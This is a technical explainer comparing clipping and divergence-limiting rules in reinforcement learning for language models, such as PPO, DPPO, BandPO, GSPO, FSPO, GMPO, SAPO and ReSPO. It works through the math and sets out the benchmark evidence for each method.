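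Clipping each token's ratio does not prevent a large change in the probability of the whole response. Suppose the rollout policy gave each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.84, so the whole response had a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁶. If training raises every token's probability by 19%, to 0.9996, each ratio is 1.19. This is within a clip of 0.2, so the clip leaves every token's gradient unchanged. The response's probability is now 0.67, and its ratio is 1.19 to the thousandth power, or about 3.5 × 10⁷⁵. The first-order approximation, 1 + 1,000 × 0.19, gives 191.

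Real updates are much smaller, and token ratios above and below 1 partly cancel. In the GRPO runs of Wang, Liu and colleagues, the average ratio was about 1.0004, slightly higher for responses with a positive advantage than for those with a negative one. If all 10,000 tokens of a long response had a ratio of 1.0004, the response's ratio would still be about 55. Whether per-token changes stay this small depends on the learning rate and on how many updates the trainer takes before generating new text, not on a clip at 1.2.

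Tightening the clip would not solve the problem. To guarantee that the ratio of a 1,000-token response stays below 1.2, each token's ratio would have to stay below about 1.00018. The training and inference engines often compute probabilities for the same token that differ by more than that. If a token's probability is 0.500 in the inference engine and 0.501 in the training engine, its ratio is 1.002 before any policy update.

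## Limiting the whole next-token distribution

The importance ratio of a sampled token can leave PPO's clipping range after a tiny change in the token's probability, yet stay inside it after a large one. Qi and colleagues therefore still apply the limit at each generation step, but measure how far the whole next-token distribution has moved. Their method, DPPO, still weights each token by its own ratio and replaces only the test that decides which tokens to exclude from the gradient.

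### A distance estimated from one token

The earlier three-token example, in which total variation (TV) was half the average of |ratio − 1|, is a case of a general identity. To derive it, multiply and divide each term of the TV sum by the rollout probability $\mu(a)$ of token $a$:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}=\frac12\sum_a|\pi(a)-\mu(a)|=\frac12\sum_a\mu(a)\left|\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\right|=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[|\rho(a)-1|\big]$$

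PPO compares $|\rho-1|$ with $\epsilon$ only for the token that the rollout policy sampled. In effect, it estimates the total variation distance (TV) from one sample and caps the estimate at $\epsilon/2$, which is 0.1 at the usual setting of $\epsilon=0.2$.

A single draw gives a poor estimate of TV when the vocabulary contains many rare tokens. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. If all other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion, TV is 0.0099. The rollout policy samples the rare token once in 10,000 draws on average. The ratio is then 100, and PPO removes the gradient if the advantage is positive. For any other token, the ratio is 0.99. The mean of $|\rho-1|$ is 0.0198, twice the TV, but the standard deviation is about 0.99, fifty times the mean.

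The opposite error occurs with common tokens. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.808, just inside PPO's range of 0.8 to 1.2, so a negative advantage still pushes it down. Yet this change shifts 0.19 of the total probability to other tokens, about 19 times as much as the rare token's rise.

Rare tokens appear often enough to matter. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* found that 7.8% of tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, had a rollout probability of 0.01 or less. Qi and colleagues compared the training and inference engines with identical weights and found that the ratios of rare tokens fluctuated widely, while the changes in probability stayed small. A ratio test can therefore remove gradients because of rounding alone.

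### DPPO's mask

DPPO optimises the token-level surrogate with a mask $M_t$ on each token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t M_t\,\rho_t\,\hat A_t\Big],\qquad M_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }\hat A_t(\rho_t-1)>0\text{ and }D_t>\delta\\1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

As under PPO's clip, a token keeps its gradient if the update would bring it back towards its old probability. Otherwise, the trainer gives the token zero weight if $D_t$, the divergence between the old and new next-token distributions, exceeds the threshold $\delta$. Replacing $D_t$ with $|\rho_t-1|$ recovers PPO's clip.

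The mask does not bound the importance weight. The rare token above would pass the mask and enter the update with a weight of 100, so Qi and colleagues capped the weights at 5 in their large runs.

Calculating $D_t$ exactly requires about 100,000 probabilities from each policy at every position, which is too much to store. The binary approximation merges every token except the sampled one into a single group. TV then reduces to the change in the sampled token's probability, $|\pi(y_t)-\mu(y_t)|$, which the trainer can calculate from values it already has. Dividing by $\mu(y_t)$ turns a limit of $\delta$ on this change into a clip that keeps the ratio within $1\pm\delta/\mu(y_t)$. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) uses this form. With $\delta=0.15$, a token that starts at 0.01 can reach a ratio of 16 before it loses its gradient, and its ratio has no lower limit, while a token that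 starts at 0.99 has a lower limit of 0.848.

A binary version of KL divergence works the same way:

$$D_t=\mu(y_t)\ln\frac{\mu(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}+(1-\mu(y_t))\ln\frac{1-\mu(y_t)}{1-\pi(y_t)}$$

With Qi and colleagues' threshold of 0.05, a token whose probability starts at 0.99 loses its gradient once that probability falls to about 0.92.

The top-K approximation keeps more detail by tracking the 20 most probable tokens under the rollout policy, plus the sampled token if it is not among them, and merging the rest. Twenty was the most the inference software would return. Both approximations can underestimate the true divergence but never overestimate it, because opposite changes in probability within a merged group cancel. For top-K TV, the error is at most the average of the probabilities the two policies give to the merged group. This error was small in one training run, where the top 20 tokens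 held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps.

### Movement among tokens that were not sampled

The binary version does not measure probability that moves between two unsampled tokens. Suppose the sampled token stays at 0.4 while another token falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and a third rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The true TV and the top-K version are both 0.4, but the binary version is 0.

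Despite this omission, Qi and colleagues got similar training scores when they trained the 30-billion-parameter model with each approximation. This is probably because updating one token's probability mostly scales the others up or down together, and the binary measure is exact when the probabilities of all the unsampled tokens move in the same direction.

The unsampled tokens also affect whether an update increases the divergence. DPPO measures distance over the distribution but still reads direction from the sampled token's ratio. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, derive the rate at which KL divergence changes when a gradient step raises the sampled token $k$:

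$$\dot D=(\pi_k-\mu_k)+\sum_i\pi_i(\mu_i-\pi_i)$$

The first term has the same sign as $\rho-1$, which DPPO uses. The sum is the effect on the rest of the distribution, since probabilities must still add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have rollout probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 and current probabilities of 0.72, 0.12 and 0.16. The KL divergence is 0.166, above the threshold of 0.15 that Zhou and colleagues use. If the sampled token is the middle one and its advantage is positive, DPPO masks it because its ratio is already 1.2. But $\dot D$ is 0.02 − 0.12 = −0.10, so the update would reduce the divergence. Raising the middle token's probability lowers that of the first, which has grown too much. The binary version can never detect such a case, because with only two groups the sign of $\dot D$ always equals that of $\rho-1$.

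Zhou and colleagues measured how often the new rule and DPPO's rule disagree, using 61 batches of 1,024 responses. On average, 1,435 tokens per batch exceeded the threshold, and the rules differed on about 82 of them. The divergence then grew for 34.2% of the disputed tokens that the new rule kept and 36.9% of those that DPPO's rule kept. The new rule also gave higher mathematics scores in all four training settings, a larger benefit than one would expect from so few changed decisions.

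### Lifting the clip for rare tokens

Qi and colleagues tested whether PPO's clip slows learning by restricting rare tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and removed the clip only for tokens whose rollout probability was below a cutoff. The baseline allowed probability ratios from 0.8 to 1.28, and most of the tokens it clipped had probabilities below 0.15. With a cutoff of 0.1, training reward rose substantially faster than with the normal clip.

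They then removed one bound at a time for these tokens:

- With only the upper bound removed, rare tokens in successful responses could keep gaining probability. Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities, stayed high, but learning was hardly faster.
- With only the lower bound removed, rare tokens in failed responses could keep losing probability. Reward rose much faster at first, then fell as entropy collapsed.
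- With both bounds removed, training was fast and stable.

The result complicates the case for DAPO, which raises only the upper bound. Most of the early learning speed came from letting the model suppress unlikely tokens in wrong answers, but loosening the upper bound too was necessary to keep the model's outputs varied. DPPO loosens both bounds for rare tokens. The experiment measured only training reward on one small model, so it is better evidence about learning speed than about final ability.

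Qi and colleagues also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often in a 4-billion-parameter model. They take the presence of numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since" as evidence that the clip blocks tokens important for reasoning. This evidence is weak because the lists rank tokens by raw count, and common tokens would rank high under almost any rule. The lists also contain "the", "a" and commas.

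### Results on competition mathematics

In their main comparison, Qi and colleagues tested DPPO against GRPO with a raised upper bound and against CISPO, which caps token weights but masks nothing. They trained models on about 13,000 problems and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, with 32 attempts per problem. All three methods used ratios measured from the rollout policy, so this is a fairer test of the masking rule than many comparisons between named algorithms.

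The experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base included runs with and without routing replay, which records which experts each token passed through in the inference engine and sends it through the same ones in the training engine. Developers widely regard replay as necessary for training mixture-of-experts models stably. Without it, CISPO collapsed, and GRPO improved more slowly than DPPO and finished lower. DPPO without replay outscored both baselines with replay, and adding replay improved DPPO further. DPPO also did better on Qwen3-8B-Base and on the post-trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, where GRPO collapsed.

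Mao and colleagues later ran the same three methods as baselines for their own. Their scores average 16 attempts per problem on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME, taking each method's best result within a fixed number of steps:

| Model | GRPO | CISPO | DPPO (top-K TV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.91% | 28.82% | 28.19% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.89% | 11.87% | 10.90% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.96% | 29.58% | 28.89% |
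| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 38.19% | collapsed | 49.23% |

DPPO beat GRPO on every model, by 11 points on the largest. CISPO, which masks nothing, did slightly better than DPPO on the three smaller models and fell behind only where it became unstable.

These results support looser limits on rare tokens more clearly than tighter limits on common ones. Qi and colleagues set the binary TV threshold to 0.2 in most of the large runs. DPPO would then allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, because the probability changes by only 0.19. Its lower limit on the probability ratio, $1-0.2/\mu(y_t)$, is never stricter than GRPO's 0.8, and its upper limit is stricter only for tokens that start between about 0.74 and 0.80. The TV version's gains therefore came almost entirely from keeping gradients that GRPO would have removed. The binary KL version is stricter on common tokens and also beat GRPO.

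The best threshold may depend on the setting. Qi and colleagues found little difference between TV thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* tuned DPPO on the same base model and found that 0.15 worked best at normal numerical precision and 0.6 when both engines used 8-bit numbers.

### Probability-dependent bounds

Three related designs change either how trainers set the bounds or what happens to a token as it approaches them. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the bounds from a chosen divergence, by finding how high or low the sampled token's probability could go while the whole distribution stayed within a divergence of $\delta$. The paper proves that these extremes occur when the probabilities of all the other tokens are rescaled by a common factor, which reduces a problem with about 100,000 unknowns to an equation in one ratio.

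For TV, BandPO's bounds are $1\pm\delta/\mu(y_t)$, the same as DPPO's binary rule. For KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, they match DPPO's binary KL test. BandPO therefore mainly adds a derivation and separate evidence rather than a new boundary. The KL bounds have no closed form, so the trainer finds them numerically or looks them up in a precomputed table.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a token starts with a probability of 0.08, and a clip of 0.2 lets it rise by only 0.016, to 0.096. Allowing a rise of 0.4 would require a clip of about 5, which would not restrict a token that starts at 0.8. BandPO with a KL radius of 0.05 lets the token that starts at 0.08 rise to about 0.19.

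On four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, BandPO's average score on three mathematics competitions was 2.4 to 4.4 points higher than GRPO's and 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than that of GRPO with a raised upper bound. BandPO clipped about as many tokens as ordinary GRPO, but almost none of its clipping came from rare tokens hitting the upper bound, which made up about 20% of all clipping under the fixed clips. On the 3-billion-parameter model, final entropy was about 0.2 with BandPO and 0.02 with GRPO.

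Li and colleagues also loosened BandPO's bounds for common tokens to match the raised fixed clip. Average scores fell on all four models, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The drop is small, but it is more direct evidence than the DPPO runs that strict limits on common tokens help.

### Penalties in place of a mask

*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which appeared a month before DPPO, removes the clip and subtracts a penalty for spread in the ratios:

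$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t\hat A_t-\lambda(\rho_t-1)^2\big]$$

For small changes, KL divergence is about half the variance of the ratio, so the penalty approximates a limit on the whole distribution when averaged over many tokens. Its effect on a single token still depends on that token's ratio, because the penalty changes the advantage to $\hat A_t-2\lambda(\rho_t-1)$. With the paper's $\lambda$ of 0.04 and an advantage of 1, the gradient reverses once the ratio exceeds 13.5. The method therefore most strongly resists large relative changes in the probabilities of rare tokens, which DPPO was designed to permit.

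The evidence for this penalty is uneven. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty on fresh responses scored 29.45% across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 29.23% for GRPO and 30.87% for GRPO with a raised upper clipping bound. Trained with the penalty and responses reused from the last four rounds, it scored 34.17%. On models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the better of the two penalty versions beat GRPO with the raised bound by less than 0.2 points. The penalty is promising mainly as a way to make old responses usable, but only the 1.5-billion-parameter model showed a large gain in final score.

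The smooth divergence penalty in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, published in June 2026, keeps DPPO's binary TV measure but replaces the abrupt cutoff. It multiplies the penalty by the token's rollout probability and by the size of its advantage:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t\rho_t\hat A_t-\frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\delta}\,\mu(y_t)(\rho_t-1)^2\Big]$$

Since $\mu(y_t)(\rho_t-1)$ is the change in the token's probability, differentiating multiplies each token's normal gradient by $1-|\pi(y_t)-\mu(y_t)|/\delta$ when the update moves that probability further from its value under the rollout policy. With $\delta=0.2$, the gradient is halved after a change of 0.1, is zero at 0.2 and reverses beyond that. When the update moves the probability back toward its rollout value, the multiplier is $1+|\pi(y_t)-\mu(y_t)|/\delta$, so the gradient is larger than normal.

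In six training settings, this method matched or exceeded the best of the baselines, which included DPPO. The paper attributes this mainly to the corrective gradient beyond the boundary, but its experiments set $\delta$ to 12.5. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so by the paper's formula the multiplier stays between 0.92 and 1.08 and never reverses the gradient. This is close to training without a limit, which lost accuracy in three of the six settings. The scores are still evidence for the method as run, but the corrective gradient does not explain them.

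The rules treat the two examples from the start of this section very differently. The table shows the multiplier each rule applies to a token's normal gradient, before any cap on importance weights. The advantage is 1 for the rising token and −1 for the falling one.

| Rule and setting | Rare token, 0.0001 to 0.01 | Common token, 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clip, 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| DPPO, binary TV, 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
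| DPPO, binary TV, 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| DPPO, binary KL, or BandPO, KL, 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Ratio-variance penalty, 0.04 | −6.92 | 0.985 |
| Smooth divergence penalty, 12.5 | 0.999 | 0.985 |

### Small changes over a long response

All these rules apply to each position separately, so even with a perfect measure of the next-token distribution, they would leave the total change in a response uncontrolled, as PPO's clip does. The theory behind DPPO also relies on a per-position limit, and its guarantee weakens as responses get longer. Qi and colleagues prove that the true improvement is at least the surrogate minus $2\xi T(T-1)D_{\max}^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward, $T$ is the maximum response length and $D_{\max}$ is the largest next-token TV after any prefix. For 1,000 tokens, a maximum reward of 1 and a TV of 0.2, the subtracted term is 79,920, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing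 the term to 0.1 would require a TV of no more than about 0.0002 at every position. They also prove a bound whose subtracted term grows only in proportion to length, but at a TV of 0.2 per token that term is still 800.

Mao and colleagues object that a uniform threshold does not depend on the preceding tokens. A series of permitted changes can move the prefix far from what the rollout policy would have generated, but the same threshold still applies to the next token.

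## Limiting the average likelihood change of a response

Limits on tokens and next-token distributions apply to each position separately, so many small permitted changes can still add up. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in July 2025, instead limits the average change in the log-probability of a response's tokens. If this average rises too far when the advantage is positive, or falls too far when it is negative, none of the response's tokens contribute to the gradient.

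### The unit of the reward

Zheng and colleagues argue in the GSPO paper that importance weighting works only as an average over many samples, whereas GRPO has only one sampled token from each next-token distribution. In their view, the token weight therefore adds noise instead of correcting for the change in policy. This noise builds up over long responses, and clipping makes it worse. They had seen GRPO runs collapse and not recover, even after they returned to an earlier checkpoint, retuned the clipping range, allowed longer responses or changed the prompts.

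They therefore apply both the correction and the clip to the unit that receives the reward, the complete response. GSPO replaces the token ratios $\rho_{i,t}$ of response $i$ with their geometric mean:

$$\bar\rho_i=\Big(\prod_t\rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/|y_i|}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\ln\rho_{i,t}\Big)$$

Without the root, a few tokens could swing the ratio dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. The objective has the same form as PPO's, with one term per response:

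$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\bar\rho_i\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\bar\rho_i,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big)\Big]$$

Before clipping, the two methods give response $i$ these gradients:

$$\text{GRPO:}\quad\frac{\hat A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t\rho_{i,t}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

$$\text{GSPO:}\quad\frac{\hat A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t\bar\rho_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

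GRPO and GSPO differ only in the weight they give each token. If four tokens have ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 16, GRPO gives the last one 16 times the weight of the others, unless the clip removes it. GSPO gives all four a weight of 2.

A variant called GSPO-token allows tokens in the same response to have different advantages, which can be useful in conversations with several turns. It multiplies the response ratio by a factor that always equals 1 but passes the gradient to the individual token. If all tokens share the same advantage, it is identical to GSPO. If the advantages differ in sign, clipping can remove the gradient from only some of the tokens. When the response ratio is above the clipping range, tokens with a positive advantage lose their gradient, while tokens with a negative advantage keep it.

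Both gradients divide by the length of the response, but not all developers who use GSPO average the loss this way. *Vero* (2026), an open recipe for visual reasoning, averages within each response and then across responses, as the original GSPO does. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, averages the GSPO loss over all tokens.

### Faster learning with more clipping

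Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. GSPO's clipping range extended 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. GRPO's range, which they tuned carefully, extended 0.2 below and 0.27 above. With the same compute, GSPO reached a higher training reward and higher scores on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, even though it clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did. They take this to suggest that GRPO's token gradients are noisy and make poor use of the samples.

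Zheng and colleagues also found that each update changed about 10% of the experts that the model activated for the same response. Such changes make token ratios jump, and GRPO needed routing replay to converge, while GSPO trained stably without it. They explain that a mixture-of-experts model still models language well when its routing changes, so the likelihood of a whole response stays fairly steady. Averaging also helps because unrelated errors in thousands of token ratios largely cancel.

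The experiment compares two complete methods that differ in their weights, clips and use of replay, so it is stronger evidence for GSPO as a whole than for the response being the right unit at which to limit updates.

Other teams have found much smaller differences. Three papers compare their own methods with GRPO and GSPO: *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (Min, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026). The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks. The benchmarks differ between teams, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

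| Team | Model | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao, Xiao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.1% | 28.2% |
| Mao, Xiao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 47.7% | 47.0% |
| Min and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 39.7% | 39.3% |
| Min and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.1% | 53.6% |
| Min and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 54.8% | 55.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, 8 updates per batch | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 49.0% | 49.7% |
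| Chen and colleagues, 16 updates per batch | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 47.7% | 48.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, 32 updates per batch | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 49.2% | 46.2% |

GSPO leads in five rows, but never by more than about a point. Chen and colleagues estimate a standard error of nearly two points for each of their scores on the 30-billion-parameter model. GRPO has the largest lead, three points, in the setting with the oldest responses, where a better limit should matter most.

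### Token ratios as importance weights

The statistical argument for GSPO is weaker than its results. An importance weight based on a single sample gives a noisy but unbiased estimate. Suppose the old policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, the current policy chooses the first with probability 0.6, and only the first earns a reward of 1. One draw from the old policy gives a weighted reward of either 1.2 or 0. These average to 0.6, which is the current policy's expected reward. Averaging over more draws reduces the noise, and a training batch contains millions of tokens. GSPO's weights are also based on one draw each, so the single-sample objection applies to them too.

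A token ratio corrects for the choice of token at its prefix but not for the frequency of the prefix.

GSPO still gives a biased estimate of the reward, because it weights each response by a root of its importance ratio instead of the ratio itself. If the two tokens in the example were two 100-token responses, the rewarded response's true ratio would be 1.2, but GSPO's ratio would be the hundredth root of 1.2, or about 1.002. The estimated reward would then be 0.501 instead of 0.6, and more samples would not correct the error.

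Inside its clipping range, GSPO's weight stays between 0.9997 and 1.0004, so in practice the method gives all tokens a weight of about 1 and filters out some responses. This may do little harm, since fixing every token ratio at 1 left GRPO's accuracy about the same in the Qwen3-4B experiment described earlier. It matters more for another proposal in the GSPO paper, to take old probabilities straight from the inference engine instead of recomputing them. A weight near 1 could not replace the token-level correction for engine differences, and training collapsed when the Qwen team later removed that correction.

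Besides the first-order approximation described earlier, a second reply to the argument for matching units comes from Qi and colleagues, who show that the token-level surrogate has the same gradient as the classical one if each token's advantage is the response's reward minus a baseline for the prompt. The Qwen team itself returned to token clipping within five months. In their paper on stabilising training, Zheng and colleagues clip tokens at 0.2 and 0.27, the range that the GSPO paper had used for GRPO. They leave response-level clipping to future work because token clipping had worked well enough. They also argue that dividing by response length, as GSPO's gradient does, biases the objective.

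### Changes that the average hides

A limit on the average log-ratio can be useful even if the ratio is a poor importance weight. How useful it is depends on which changes it restricts. The table compares GSPO's range of 0.9997 to 1.0004 with PPO's 0.8 to 1.2.

| Change in the response | GSPO ratio | GSPO's range | PPO's range | Full response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.001 | 1.001 | outside | all tokens inside | 2.72 |
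| 500 tokens at 1.1 and 500 at 1/1.1 | 1 | inside | all tokens inside | 1 |
| One token of 1,000 falls from 0.9 to 0.001 | 0.9932 | outside | one token outside | 0.0011 |
| One token of 30,000 falls from 0.9 to 0.001 | 0.99977 | inside | one token outside | 0.0011 |

In the first row, small changes within the token limits have made the response 2.72 times as probable. If the response's advantage is positive, GSPO removes it from the update. However, the permitted change in likelihood depends on length. An average ratio of 1.0004 makes a 1,000-token response 1.49 times as probable and, as calculated earlier, a 10,000-token response about 55 times as probable.

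In the second row, the increases and decreases cancel exactly, so GSPO's ratio is 1, as it would be if the policy had not changed. But if the old probabilities were all 0.5, total variation (TV) is at least 0.045 at every position. With token ratios of 1.5 and 1/1.5, GSPO's ratio would still be 1, while PPO would clip half of the tokens.

Positive and negative log-ratios in a response usually cancel in part. For tokens drawn from the old policy, the expected log-ratio at each position is minus the KL divergence, which is much smaller than a typical log-ratio. When a choice between two equally likely tokens shifts to 0.55 and 0.45, the log-ratios are about 0.095 and −0.105, but their mean is only −0.005. GSPO's average therefore depends more on which tokens are in the response than on how far the policy has moved.

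The last two rows show the same fall in one token's probability, a log-ratio of −6.8, in responses of 1,000 and 30,000 tokens. Dividing by the response length gives −0.0068 in the shorter response, well outside GSPO's range, and −0.00023 in the longer one, which is inside it. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the fall is within the limit in any response longer than about 22,700 tokens. In the shorter response, if the advantage is negative, GSPO discards the other 999 tokens as well. Averaging makes GSPO tolerant of routing errors, but it also hides a large change to a single token in a long response.

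### Clipping short and long responses equally

Mao, Xiao and colleagues identified a related effect of length. The full log-ratio of a response is the sum of its token log-ratios, and the spread of this sum grows roughly with the square root of the response's length. Across 217,454 responses, they measured a standard deviation of about $0.0304\sqrt{L}$ for a response of $L$ tokens. GSPO's limit on the sum grows in proportion to $L$, so short responses cross it more often than long ones. When the full ratio is limited to a fixed range instead, long responses cross the limit more often.

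Fair Sequence Policy Optimization (FSPO) lets the limit grow with $\sqrt L$ as well. The next table applies the FSPO paper's formula to three lengths, assuming that increases and decreases are equally likely. It uses a coefficient of 0.03 for FSPO, a width of 0.0003 for GSPO, and an upper bound of 1.667 for the fixed range, as in the paper's baseline. The clip acts on only one side of the range for each sign of the advantage, so roughly half of the responses outside the range lose their gradient.

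| Response length | Outside fixed range on full ratio | Outside GSPO's range | Outside FSPO's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 60% | 75% | 32% |
| 10,000 tokens | 87% | 32% | 32% |
| 30,000 tokens | 92% | 9% | 32% |

The share of clipped responses followed these patterns in training. With the fixed range, responses eventually grew very long and filled with padding. Mao, Xiao and colleagues suggest that clipping removed long wrong answers from the update, so training did little to discourage them.

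FSPO's best average score on Qwen3-8B-Base was 49.8%, compared with 47.0% for GSPO. But FSPO also uses the full response ratio as its importance weight, so the two methods differ in both weight and clip. The fixed-range baseline uses the same weight as FSPO, so comparing those two better isolates the effect of the clip. The baseline scored 47.8% on the 8-billion-parameter model and slightly beat FSPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter one, by 29.4% to 29.2%. Widening the fixed range to allow ratios up to 20 did not help, which suggests that FSPO gained from treating responses of different lengths equally and not just from a looser limit.

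FSPO ignores the average downward drift in the log-ratio, which is the sum of the KL divergences at each position. This drift was small in the FSPO experiments, but it grows in proportion to response length, while the spread of the log-ratio grows only with the square root of length. Ignoring the drift therefore becomes less safe as responses get longer.

### Response weights with token clips

Geometric-mean policy optimisation (GMPO) uses the same weight as GSPO but applies the limit to each token instead of to the whole response. To reduce GRPO's sensitivity to outliers, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization*, replace its arithmetic mean of token terms with a geometric mean. Without clipping, GMPO's objective is the same as GSPO's. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) generalises both means into a single adjustable family.

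GMPO clips each token's ratio between $e^{-0.4}$ and $e^{0.4}$, or about 0.67 and 1.49, before taking the mean. An extreme token then loses its own gradient, while the rest of the response still contributes. Zhao and colleagues rejected response-level clipping because it discards useful tokens and because token ratios spread more widely when they tried it. Their trial used the same wide bounds, so they did not test GSPO's much narrower range.

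With a 7-billion-parameter model, GMPO averaged 63.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 59.3% for GRPO. Min and colleagues later compared GMPO with GSPO under the same conditions. GMPO scored 3.0 points higher with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 0.1 with a 4-billion one and 3.3 with a 30-billion one. Because the two methods use the same weight and differ mainly in how they clip, these results are some of the more direct evidence against clipping whole responses.

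Min and colleagues' own method, dynamic hybrid policy optimisation (DHPO), mixes the two ratios:

$$m_{i,t}=w_{i,t}\,\rho_{i,t}+(1-w_{i,t})\,\bar\rho_i$$

One version of DHPO sets $w_{i,t}$ to 0.5 everywhere, and the other puts more weight on the token ratio where the model is uncertain about the next token. DHPO clips each ratio separately before mixing them. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the two versions averaged 59.2% and 59.7%, compared with 55.4% for GSPO and 58.7% for GMPO.

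DHPO does little to limit the average likelihood change of a response. It uses the range 0.8 to 1.28 for both the token and response ratios, and an average over thousands of tokens almost never leaves that range. The response ratio therefore acts mostly as a constant close to 1 that pulls the token weights closer together. It also preserves some gradient after a token's own ratio is clipped. For example, with equal mixing, a token in a correct answer with a ratio of 1.5 loses the token half of its gradient but keeps the response half, with a weight of about 0.5. DHPO's gains are therefore better evidence for steadier weights and softer token clipping than for limiting both tokens and responses.

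### Soft gates

In November 2025, the Qwen team published a successor to GSPO. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, object that a few badly shifted tokens can make GSPO discard thousands of useful ones. Soft adaptive policy optimisation (SAPO) has no cutoff. It multiplies each token's normal gradient by a gate that falls smoothly as the ratio leaves 1:

$$g(\rho)=\operatorname{sech}^2\Big(\frac{\tau}{2}(\rho-1)\Big)$$

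The function sech² is a bell-shaped curve with a peak of 1, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly it falls. With $\tau=1$, the gate is 0.99 at a ratio of 1.2, 0.79 at 2 and 0.07 at 5. At a ratio of 40 it is practically zero, so SAPO suppresses tokens with negative advantages and extreme ratios, which PPO leaves unbounded.

Gao and colleagues describe SAPO as coherent at the response level. They prove that when token ratios are near 1 and vary little within a response, the average gate is close to the gate evaluated at GSPO's ratio, $\operatorname{sech}^2(\tfrac{\tau}{2}\ln\bar\rho_i)$. The error is at most $\tau^2/4$ times the variance of the token log-ratios. In more than 100,000 responses, that variance was usually below 0.02, so the error was usually below about 0.005.

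The proof shows that the two updates have a similar form, but their limits differ greatly in strength. At an average ratio of 1.0004, GSPO removes a correct answer from the update, while SAPO's gate is still about 0.99999996. SAPO therefore barely limits gradual change across a response and is better understood as a soft limit on individual tokens.

In tests on a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch and settings from the GSPO paper, both GSPO and GRPO with routing replay collapsed early. SAPO trained for longer without replay and reached higher scores. Response-level clipping evidently does not guarantee stability, although the original GSPO run on a model of the same kind was stable throughout.

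SAPO uses a slightly higher temperature for tokens with a negative advantage. Lowering the probability of one token raises the probability of many others, most of them unsuitable, so Gao and colleagues consider these updates riskier. With the positive temperature fixed at 1, training was most stable at a negative temperature of 1.05 and least stable at 0.95. At a ratio of 2, the gate is 0.77 with the first setting and 0.80 with the second. This gap is small, so it would take repeated runs to show that the temperature caused the difference in stability.

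Chen and colleagues apply a soft weight to the whole response instead. They object that GSPO's root depends on length, so the same change in likelihood counts differently in short and long responses. Their method, ReSPO, uses the full response ratio $W$ and two curves:

$$\phi^{+}(W)=\tfrac12(1+W)\,e^{1-W},\qquad\phi^{-}(W)=\sqrt W\,e^{2(1-\sqrt W)}$$

The first curve applies to responses with a positive advantage. It is 1 when $W=1$, about 0.05 when $W=5$, and rises to 1.36 as $W$ approaches 0, so good responses that have become less likely keep a strong gradient. The second curve applies to responses with a negative advantage and falls to zero at both extremes of $W$. Like the reciprocal weights in ASPO, the first curve gives up exact importance weighting to control which samples affect the update most.

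With 16 or 32 updates per batch, ReSPO had the highest average benchmark score on both models tested. On the 30-billion-parameter model, it scored 52.5% with 16 updates and 51.2% with 32, compared with 48.6% and 46.2% for GSPO. With 8 updates, the methods scored about the same on that model. ReSPO differs from GSPO in both its weights and its lack of a hard clip, so the results do not show how much the root lowers scores.

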